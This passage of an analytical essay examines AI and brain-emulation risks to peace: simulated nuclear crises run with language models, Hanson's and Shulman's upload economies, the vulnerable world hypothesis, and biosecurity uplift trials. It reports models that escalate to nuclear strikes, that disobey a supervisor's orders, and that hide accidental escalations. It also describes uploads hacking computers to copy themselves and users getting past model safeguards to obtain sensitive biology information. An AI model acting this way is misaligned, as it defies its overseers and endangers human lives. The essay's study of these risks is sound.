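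A credible promise could prevent such a war. In the example, A would keep the peace if it could count on at least 56% of the prize after its decline. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise if AI gave it a decisive advantage over its rivals. It concludes that this would be very hard if the rivals were confident that the United States would gain that advantage and use it against them. If they had serious doubts about this, which the paper describes as more realistic, measures to demonstrate restraint might reassure them enough to avoid a preventive war.

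### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't experiment with real nuclear crises, so they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 for twelve newer models, which sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

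Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a more elaborate simulation in February 2026. The models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the early Cold War. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army. State Beta had 347 warheads, a huge army and a leader with a reputation for unpredictability. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns in all.

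On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. The models received a description of each action but not the score Payne had assigned to it. The scores ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

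Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even a warning, it had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced with something one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident was informed that the result was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider explaining them, but no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Opponents tended to treat the accidents as deliberate aggression.

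No model ever made a concession or surrendered, although the simulation offered eight ways to do so, the smallest being a symbolic gesture. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but seldom in response to threats. After one model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

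Deadlines made GPT-5.2 escalate further and win more often. In nine of the games the scenario set no deadline, though play stopped after 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six out of eight, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from deploying nuclear weapons near the front to threatening an enemy's cities. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its games without deadlines but only two of six with them.

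All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. In one of these games, it had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as limited to military targets. Claude often threatened the enemy's cities but never attacked them.

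### What the 95% figure means

Other writers often quote a figure of 95% from Payne's study, but they use it for both tactical nuclear use and nuclear signalling. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. The press release from Payne's university, King's College London, is titled *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), but it quotes Payne saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. His paper contains both claims.

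The 95% figure is right for nuclear signalling. Only one of the 42 sides in the 21 games never made a nuclear signal, so both sides made one in 20 games.

For nuclear use, 95% is an upper limit. Payne counted every game in which a side reached a score of 450 or more, the level he assigned to a limited nuclear strike. But his appendix lists two actions above 450 that are only threats, a "Strategic Nuclear Threat" (850) and a "Final Nuclear Warning" (950), so a side could pass the threshold without using a nuclear weapon. The appendix appears to record three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used nuclear weapons. If all three came from games in which nobody used them later, the true figure would be 17 games out of 21, or 81%.

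Nuclear use was therefore common, probably occurring in 81% to 95% of games. Some of these strikes may have been accidental, since a threat against enemy forces was only one step below a limited strike. A single strike in a game of up to 40 turns was enough for that game to count.

### Limits of the design

The rules of the game favoured escalation. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more forceful action, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count dead civilians. A side that made concessions would usually lose territory and gain nothing in return. The absence of concessions may therefore reflect the rules more than any disposition of the models.

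The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they were told that their allies would desert them if they backed down. Payne found that models in the scenarios about rising and declining powers always reasoned about closing windows of opportunity, as the commitment problem predicts. But Claude's explanations referred to an instruction that the opportunity might not come again, so this is weak evidence that models would reason that way unprompted.

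The study included only 21 games and had no human players for comparison. Payne accepts that he cannot separate the effect of a deadline from that of other features of the scenarios that had one. Some of those scenarios also threatened the player's survival.

The simulation is also weak evidence about haste. A deadline reduced the number of turns, but each turn included the same stages of assessment, prediction and decision, so GPT-5.2 had as much opportunity to think before each move. It became aggressive because it was about to lose permanently. The result is more relevant to states that expect to decline than to leaders with ten minutes to decide. It suggests that seven subjective days of thought would not guarantee restraint in a mind that concluded waiting meant certain defeat.

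### Later tests

The closest thing to a replication of Payne's study gave a different result. League and Dawson set up a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the AI players choose their own goals and describe their moves freely, whereas Payne had them choose from a menu. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

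League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, and say they cannot tell whether the free choice of goals or of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. Even so, the experiment shows that language models do not resort to nuclear escalation in every setting. This is only limited reassurance, since a government that used AI in a real crisis would probably give it an objective.

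In a much larger test from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, Jensen and colleagues put single questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions covered 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation, with different countries in the leading role. The models chose among no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

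These figures are far lower than Payne's partly because they measure the share of answers that chose nuclear use, while his measure the share of games that included it. In his tournament, the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in the benchmark, about 45% of games would include at least one use. Rules that reward escalation might account for much of the remaining difference.

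The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Three models became more likely to choose nuclear options after the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. A leader who asked such a system only once, in a hurry, might get advice that it would not give again a minute later. Fast AI could make such inconsistency easier to detect, since an adviser could run the question a thousand times and report how the answers varied.

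Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames with language models should not inform policy or crisis response without an auditable case that they are safe for that use. One of his concerns is that a model may both play the actors and decide the results of their moves, so that its own assumptions become the facts of the game. Payne avoided this by scoring moves with fixed rules, though the rules introduced their own bias. Matlin considers such games useful for exposing failures in AI advisers. On that view, Payne's results are a good reason for caution but a poor basis for predicting what machines would do in a real crisis.

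### Could fast minds keep the peace better?

Some scholars expect advanced AI to make war less likely. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in a 2025 essay, *Racing Toward Clarity*, that faster development of AGI (AI that at least matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks) could make relations between nuclear powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her to support the idea that such AI might be less affected than people by the emotions and mental limits that cause miscalculation. A machine does not get tired or frightened during a long crisis, and it can consider many more explanations of an enemy's actions than a person can.

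The models Payne tested showed little of this advantage. They misread accidents as aggression, as human governments also do, and Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear threats as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 carried them out. Payne suggests that models may also lack the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If so, removing emotion could remove a safeguard as well as a source of error. But these models are no longer the most capable, and misjudgements by early 2026 systems are weak evidence about minds far better than humans at understanding others. Such minds might also judge well and still not want to cooperate.

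Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments. This could matter more than better judgement. Clearer thinking would help when rivals disagree about who is stronger, but it would not remove the commitment problem, in which rivals who both understand the situation may still fight because they have no way to enforce a promise after the balance of power changes. Machines that both sides trusted to monitor an agreement, and perhaps to carry out its penalties automatically, might make such promises enforceable.

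That trust is likely to take time to build. The superpowers took decades to develop ways of managing nuclear danger, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists yet for AI more advanced than people. If power began to shift within a year or two, governments would have to agree on safeguards before they had much experience of what could go wrong.

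## Would uploaded people be safer or more dangerous than other artificial minds?

An upload would start with a person's motives, so the amplification argument needs fewer assumptions for uploads than for any other artificial mind. It doesn't require anyone to give an upload a harmful goal or word its instructions badly, because ambition, loyalty and fear would be copied with the rest of the brain. But human motives are also the main reason to think uploads might be safer. Most people are fairly decent and predictable, while an AI designed from scratch could end up with almost any goal.

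### Are human values an advantage?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises three reasons Bostrom gave for regarding emulation as a safer route to advanced AI. People have long experience of other people, so they could predict how an upload would behave, and it could understand them in turn. It should also have human values. And emulation should arrive slowly, because it requires massive investment in equipment for recording and scanning brains. The first upload may arrive slowly for this reason, but making a second would take only another computer.

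Human values alone are little reassurance, since people who started wars had them too. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) therefore recommends great care in choosing the first person to upload, whose character could magnify or reduce the side effects. Careful choice would help, but how someone behaves among equals is poor evidence of how they would behave with a million copies of themselves and a thousandfold advantage in speed.

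Copying also concentrates the risk. Suppose one person in a hundred would abuse such power. A hundred uploads of different people would include about one abuser, whom the other 99 could resist. A hundred copies of one person would probably include none, but there would be a 1% chance that all hundred were abusers.

How predictable an upload is depends on how accurate the copy is. According to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals over milliseconds, but not how it changes over hours and days. Those slower changes are sensitive to small differences in chemistry. Some antidepressants alter how people process emotion, for example, and benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories. An upload with slightly wrong rules for these changes might stay coherent and recognisable while its learning,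 emotions and personality drifted, much as they might under long-term drug use. It could pass an interview on its first morning, but at 1,000 times human speed it would go through a year of drift in under nine hours.

The memo concludes that the safety case is weak and that uploads are not obviously more trustworthy than other AI. A more modest hope is that they would be useful for a while. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, suggested that emulation might help people build safe AI, but did not treat it as a stable end state.

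### Hanson's upload economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that people would learn to copy a brain before they learned to design a mind. They could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, just as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how it works. Hanson thought the most dramatic effects would come from making copies of the uploaded people.

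Hanson's example is a contract lawyer. Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and running an upload costs $20,000 a year. A copy could cover its running costs, repay the loan that funded its creation and still have money left. An uploaded lawyer who did not mind having copies would therefore keep making them, and pay would fall towards $20,000. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working might be copies of one person. He expected total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares in the new economy could get richer even as their wages fell.

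Uploads would also differ in speed. Hanson calculated that a human-shaped body about seven millimetres tall could move some 260 times faster than a person, with a molecular computer in its head fast enough to match. His later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of emulations, or "ems", in which the economy may double every few weeks. Ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. Most are copies of the few hundred best human workers, and most last only a few hours before they end or retire.

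Competition would favour uploads who did not mind their copies ending. Suppose making a copy costs one unit of money, and the copy has a 10% chance of earning 20 units and a 90% chance of going broke and losing its computer. The average return is two units, but nine copies in ten come to an end. An upload who thought of this as death would refuse the bet, but one who thought of it as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening would accept. If it made many such bets, it would roughly double its money each round, and after ten rounds it could afford about 1,000 times as many copies as at the start. Uploads who already thought this way would soon make up most of the population, even if nobody persuaded the others to agree.

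Hanson did not think uploads would be especially warlike. Uploaded soldiers with recent backups would have little to fear from death, but he regarded them as just another kind of cheap labour, with no clear effect on whether attack is easier than defence. He also did not expect uploads to seize power merely because they could. Many groups could do so if they coordinated, but revolts are rare among people who live and work together and more common among those who live apart. He advised letting uploads use the same institutions as everyone else, rather than banishing them or treating them as property.

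Differences in speed would make this advice hard to follow. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would find even a prompt reply from a human colleague painfully slow, and would probably make friends with minds closer to its own speed.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), feared that uploads with human-like psychology would do terrible things to the first generation of humans to meet them. At 1,000 times human speed, a thousand generations of uploads would pass during one human generation. If each had a 0.1% chance of turning on humans, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Caplan expected the danger to grow as uploads developed an identity of their own, while humans owned most of the wealth and contributed nothing to the economy. But he thought humans would stay in charge if employers copied only people with robot-like temperaments.

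Caplan's reasoning works best for causes of conflict that build up in subjective time, such as grudges and changes in culture. It works less well for causes that depend on calendar time. For example, uploads could plan a war in an afternoon, but they would still have to build or capture the weapons.

Hanson's starting point now looks unlikely. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports that if anyone ever creates uploads, it will probably be in the distant future, after AGI, or both. Purpose-built AI would then already be doing most of the work that Hanson's investors wanted copies of lawyers to do. His imagined economy is therefore a poor forecast, but the pressure he described would apply to any mind that its owners could copy and that had to earn its computing time.

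### Groups of copies

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would produce groups of related uploads whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He called such a group a superorganism. It could save an upload's state when the upload was rested and alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best results.

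The same method would make uploads reliably loyal. The group could test a saved upload thoroughly, then make any number of copies with the same motives and replace each one before its values changed. A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police this way. Its ruler would have much less reason to worry about soldiers refusing an order than a ruler with a human army.

In Shulman's starkest example, two rival powers have weapons of mass destruction. A first strike would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. People who care about their own survival would see a 90% chance of death as a disaster. A superorganism could regard the deaths as routine deletions and make new copies once it had rebuilt the hardware. The attacker would then lose much less by going to war, which worsens the commitment problem because the prospect of such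 losses is one of the main things that keep declining powers from fighting.

But the losses might be hard to replace. A strike that killed 90% of the inhabitants would probably also wreck power stations and chip factories, which take years to rebuild however fast the survivors think. Shulman imagined paying for new hardware with the spoils of war, but a first strike that destroyed a country may leave few spoils. A superorganism that understood this would be more cautious than his example implies. It might still accept a war that ordinary governments would not, and the humans on the same planet would have no backups.

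Shulman also described how copies could keep the peace. Two distrustful states could each contribute members to joint inspection teams that would work inside both countries. The teams could send only short, public messages, and the states would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved version, so that they could not carry secrets home. This is a fairly concrete proposal for the kind of enforceable promise that rivals now lack. Shulman acknowledged that the same surveillance could maintain a permanent tyranny. He expected that without some such control, competition would push uploads to make risky changes to their own minds that raised output but did some harm to their sanity or values.

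Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies have to adapt to their different jobs, and nobody may know how to merge what they have learned. A group that deletes every copy before it changes may stop innovating. Organisms and human organisations share values closely on a small scale but much less on a large one. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the same gains. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

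Hanson's reply is a good reason to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world's economy. It is less reassuring about war, because a much smaller group could still be dangerous. Hanson accepts that workers trained for the same range of tasks would often be copies of one upload and would find it a little easier to coordinate. Guards and soldiers do fairly standard work, so an army would lose less than a research laboratory if all its members were identical minds.

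### Sooner or later?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the underlying research advances. On the whole they thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), published in the same year, helps to explain this. It simulated 100,000 possible futures in which emulation had to wait for enough affordable computing power, a way to scan a whole brain, and the neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg calculated how many uploads a million dollars could run at human speed when the last of these arrived. The answer was one at most if computing power came last, but often hundreds and sometimes billions if scanning or neuroscience came last, because computing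 had already become cheap. The owners could also use the spare capacity to run fewer uploads much faster, as far as the brain's work can be divided among processors. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, and many of the model's inputs are his own guesses.

With the computers of 2026, the first uploads would be few and slow. The memo estimates that one upload running at human speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s, a standard AI chip. It projects a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per upload, that stock could run 2,000 uploads if it were used for nothing else. One upload at 1,000 times human speed would take half of the chips, assuming its brain could use that many at once. But the projected stock grows to 100 million by the end of 2027, so each year of delay in developing uploads would make their arrival more abrupt.

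Hanson had similarly argued in 1994 that delaying uploading would let the supporting technologies mature, making the change more sudden and more likely to cause military instability. Delay would also favour whoever uploaded first, because fast hardware would let a few dozen people gain long experience and fill most jobs with their copies before anyone else could compete.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be ready when emulation began to work, and the first population of uploads would be larger. If scanning came last, a few brains might become the templates for almost all uploads. But if scanning came first, emulation would have to wait for neuroscience, and Sandberg notes that a breakthrough there could come suddenly, after years of no apparent progress. Computers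 would probably be cheap by then. A more varied population of uploads might therefore mean a more abrupt transition.

It may already be too late to develop uploads before AGI. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years, and uploads are unlikely to come first. Even with superintelligent help, scanning a brain and checking the result on animals would take about another year. Uploads would then begin life in a world with abundant computing power, which Eckersley and Sandberg considered more dangerous, and among AI systems at least as capable as they were. Those systems might restrain or exploit them, and in either case uploads would no longer be the main danger.

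### Could the research produce dangerous AI first?

Trying to hurry uploads has its own risks. In an online debate in 2026, opponents of emulation research argued that it would do harm unless it succeeded almost completely. A finished upload of a trustworthy person could think fast enough to help protect humanity from other AI. But scientists would learn to emulate parts of the brain long before they could emulate a whole person, and AI companies could use what they learned. The opponents expected the parts that make people capable to be easier to reproduce than the parts that make them humane. Engineers who used machine learning to fill the gaps would make the problem worse, because they would be training the system to work well rather than to be a particular person.

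A critic in the debate largely agreed about projects that aim directly at human uploads, but defended research that maps the brain's wiring. These maps might help explain innate drives such as compassion. That knowledge could help an AI company make a system kind, though the company does not need it to make the system powerful. The critic also thought that whole-brain maps would add little to what is already known from thousands of small studies about how the cortex learns. The opponents replied that funders have a poor record of predicting which research will mainly help safety.

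Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene were less worried about the overlap. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they thought emulation research may not help AI researchers much, since copying a brain need not require understanding its algorithms. The memo estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day on average, but that sum would not bring uploads much closer either. The memo suggests that spending hundreds of billions, as the AI industry does, might bring them closer, but a programme of that size could also speed up other AI far more. The case for hurrying uploads therefore looks weak, even to someone who accepts that earlier uploads would have been safer.

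### Who controls the computers?

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the safety of brain emulation depends heavily on computer security. They judged uploads comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal.

An upload needs computing power to run. If owners can protect their computers, anyone who wants a million uploaded workers or soldiers has to buy or rent the machines, which takes money and is hard to hide. If they can't, an upload skilled at hacking could seize machines and run copies of itself, which could seize more. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* calls one such scenario "The Attacker Always Wins". If each copy captured enough computing power for one more every week, a single upload would become about a thousand in ten weeks. Governments would not know how many uploads their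 rivals controlled, or whether they would still control their own computers the next day.

The theft of copies would also harm the uploads themselves. Hanson warned that if pirates stole one copy of an upload, they might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. He expected uploads to be almost paranoid about security, and perhaps to prefer physical bodies with skulls that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in.

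The damage a thief could do depends on how much computing power an upload needs. On the memo's figures, a thief who captured 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run only about 50 uploads at human speed. If better software and hardware made uploads a thousand times more efficient, the same share of chips would run 50,000. This connects the case for early emulation to the case for strong security, because slow uploads that need a lot of computing power would limit what a thief could do.

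Security also determines whether researchers should publish their work. If the computers that run uploads can be kept secure, Eckersley and Sandberg thought that making the technology open would make it safer, because several countries could then have uploads at about the same time and outsiders could check the software for faults. If serious insecurity is unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because anyone who could steal computing time would already have the program to run. They leaned towards the hopeful view, and tentatively recommended open research and free software.

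That recommendation is harder to defend in 2026, when AI finds software flaws faster than organisations can safely patch them. Suppose people find ten flaws a week in a data centre's software, and each takes four weeks to fix. About 40 known flaws are unfixed at any time. If AI finds flaws ten times faster and each still takes four weeks to fix, that number rises to about 400. Engineers could install patches sooner by testing them less, but a bad patch can shut down the system.

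The imbalance between attackers and defenders may not last. A program that nobody changes has a limited number of flaws, and developers can use the same AI to find them before release. Defenders could also automate more of the testing. But developers keep writing new code, and old equipment can stay in use for years after its maker stops issuing patches. Uploads are probably decades away without help from advanced AI, so the state of security in 2026 is weak evidence about the world they would enter, though much better evidence about existing AI systems. A thief who stole a capable model and the computing time to run it would have a fast, skilled workforce without needing uploads.

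## Would more capable minds put mass destruction within more people's reach?

Customers, as well as thieves, could misuse such a workforce. AI companies rent capable models to almost anyone for a few dollars, and nearly all their customers use them for ordinary purposes. The worry is about the few people who would kill on a huge scale but have so far lacked the skill.

### Persson and Savulescu's argument

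The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu set out a general version of this worry in a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement, and later in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They were writing about drugs and genetic changes that might make people cleverer, but their argument also applies to artificial minds that people hire. It starts from the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Anyone with a car could kill several pedestrians in a few seconds, but few drivers will ever have the chance to save as many lives. A body or a city works only while many parts work together, so there are many more quick ways to wreck it than to make it much better.

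New knowledge gives people more power to help and to harm. Persson and Savulescu feared that it would eventually let a small group cause "Ultimate Harm", which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever and so rule out any later benefit that could make up for it. They concluded that faster growth of knowledge makes things worse in this respect until scientists also find effective ways of making people more altruistic and just. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a small amount, and thought it would be "almost crazy" to enter.

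Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replied that the potential benefits are much bigger than that, since people who live with disease or failing crops have a great deal to gain from science. She also argued that holding back has its own dangers, because cleverer scientists might solve climate change in time when people of present ability would not. Moral enhancement would also require major scientific advances, so Persson and Savulescu want to speed up one branch of science while slowing the cognitive enhancement that could help it advance.

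The gains to the sick and the hungry affect whether progress is worth its risks, but they don't reduce those risks. Fenton's point about climate change is stronger because she weighs one threat to survival against another. But she did not show that cleverer people would remove more danger than they created, nor did Persson and Savulescu show the opposite.

The philosopher John Harris objected to the remedy in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), arguing that a drug that made people unable to do wrong would take away a freedom they need in order to be good. He thought the reliable ways to improve people morally were upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking, because someone who wants to do good still has to work out what will do good. In a later debate with Savulescu in Belgrade, published as *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu 2015), he introduced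 enhancement as the improvement of powers people already have, such as speech and sight.

Harris may be right about most people, but Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on a tiny minority, and someone who wants to kill millions may fully understand the consequences. Artificial minds also weaken Harris's case, because a person who uses one gains its abilities without the education that Harris expected to improve them. However, an AI can refuse a request, unlike a pill, though this helps less if people can easily get around the refusal.

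### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

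Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this could try to ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why and some would work out the method. It could try to confiscate all glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. He expects that many cities would be destroyed before the police could stop the explosions, if they ever did.

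Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop almost every dangerous act. The world also has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

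Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, which is now more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. That is far less than an existential catastrophe. Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass and batteries |
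| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use devastating force | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | Very many people each do a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

More thinking might help most with hidden dangers. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of about six megatons. The bomb produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fast minds could check such calculations far more thoroughly, although they would also make a greater number of unfamiliar experiments possible. Type 2a belongs with the causes of war between states, and more thinking may not remove a state's incentive to strike.

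Type 1 concerns ordinary people who have extraordinary help. The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

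He claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. Hanson was sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that nobody had shown him a data series in which small groups become more destructive over time, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. This is a fair objection to claims that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because a black ball could appear without any prior trend.

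The physicist Michael Nielsen expects superintelligence to put mass destruction within more people's reach. His essay *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) describes "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. But nobody ignorant of nuclear physics would have guessed that bringing two inert lumps of metal together could destroy a city, and Nielsen thinks nature probably holds more surprises of this kind. He expects superintelligence to find them much sooner. He also points out that keeping control of AI does not solve this problem, because an entirely obedient AI would be dangerous in the hands of a doomsday cult.

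### A thousand small chances

Suppose 1,000 people or groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and their chances are independent. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 9.5% a year, and about 63% over ten years. With 10,000 such people or groups, the chance would be about 63% in a single year.

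Nobody has measured either number, so the result is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows that a danger can be large even when each person is very unlikely to cause it. The true figure could be much lower if the assumptions behind the result are wrong.

The actors' chances of success are probably not independent, because everyone would depend on the same technology. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a workable method exists. If it does, each of the 1,000 actors has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of using it successfully, and if it doesn't, none can succeed. Each actor's chance in the first year still averages 1 in 10,000. But the chance of a catastrophe that year falls to 6.3%, and over ten years it can't exceed 10%, compared with 63% before. Each year without a catastrophe would also be some evidence that no such method exists. Imitation could raise the risk again, since Bostrom expects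 that one successful attack would draw others' attention to the possibility.

Actors also differ in competence. If ten actors each had a 1 in 100 chance and the other 990 had none, the yearly risk would still be about 9.6%. If the ten instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance each, and the other 990 had the motive but not the skill, the yearly risk would be only 0.1%. An AI that raised those 990 to the level of the ten would multiply the risk nearly a hundredfold, even if it let people do only what experts could do already.

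How much AI would help depends on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that lone actors would mainly gain information and advice, and would still struggle with the physical work. Organised groups can make more use of the same advice because they can pool their skills. Laboratory insiders can get past the checks that stop outsiders, and a safeguard inside an AI model does little about that. States would gain less relative to what they can already do, but if a state's programme is large, even a small improvement might matter more than a big gain for a lone amateur.

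The calculation also leaves out defence, unless the 1 in 10,000 already allows for it. If police, laboratory checks and public health measures stopped nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk would fall from 9.5% to about 1%. A tenfold increase in the number of capable actors would raise it back to 9.5%.

### Trials with novices

Researchers can test part of this question by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. They call the difference uplift. In an early test by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with language models and some without. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were, but the models dated from the summer of 2023.

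*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run without their usual safety classifiers. Each participant worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

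AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group did, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Other results suggested that AI helped. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also did this about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

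If the same 1.4-fold gain applied to each of the 1,000 actors, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would rise from 9.5% to about 13%. With a gain at the top of the range, it would rise to about 23%. The trial did not measure anyone's chance of carrying out an attack, so these figures only give a sense of scale. They suggest that modest help to very many people could matter, but that the number of people with any real chance of success would matter more.

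The same generation of models helped people working at a computer far more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information.

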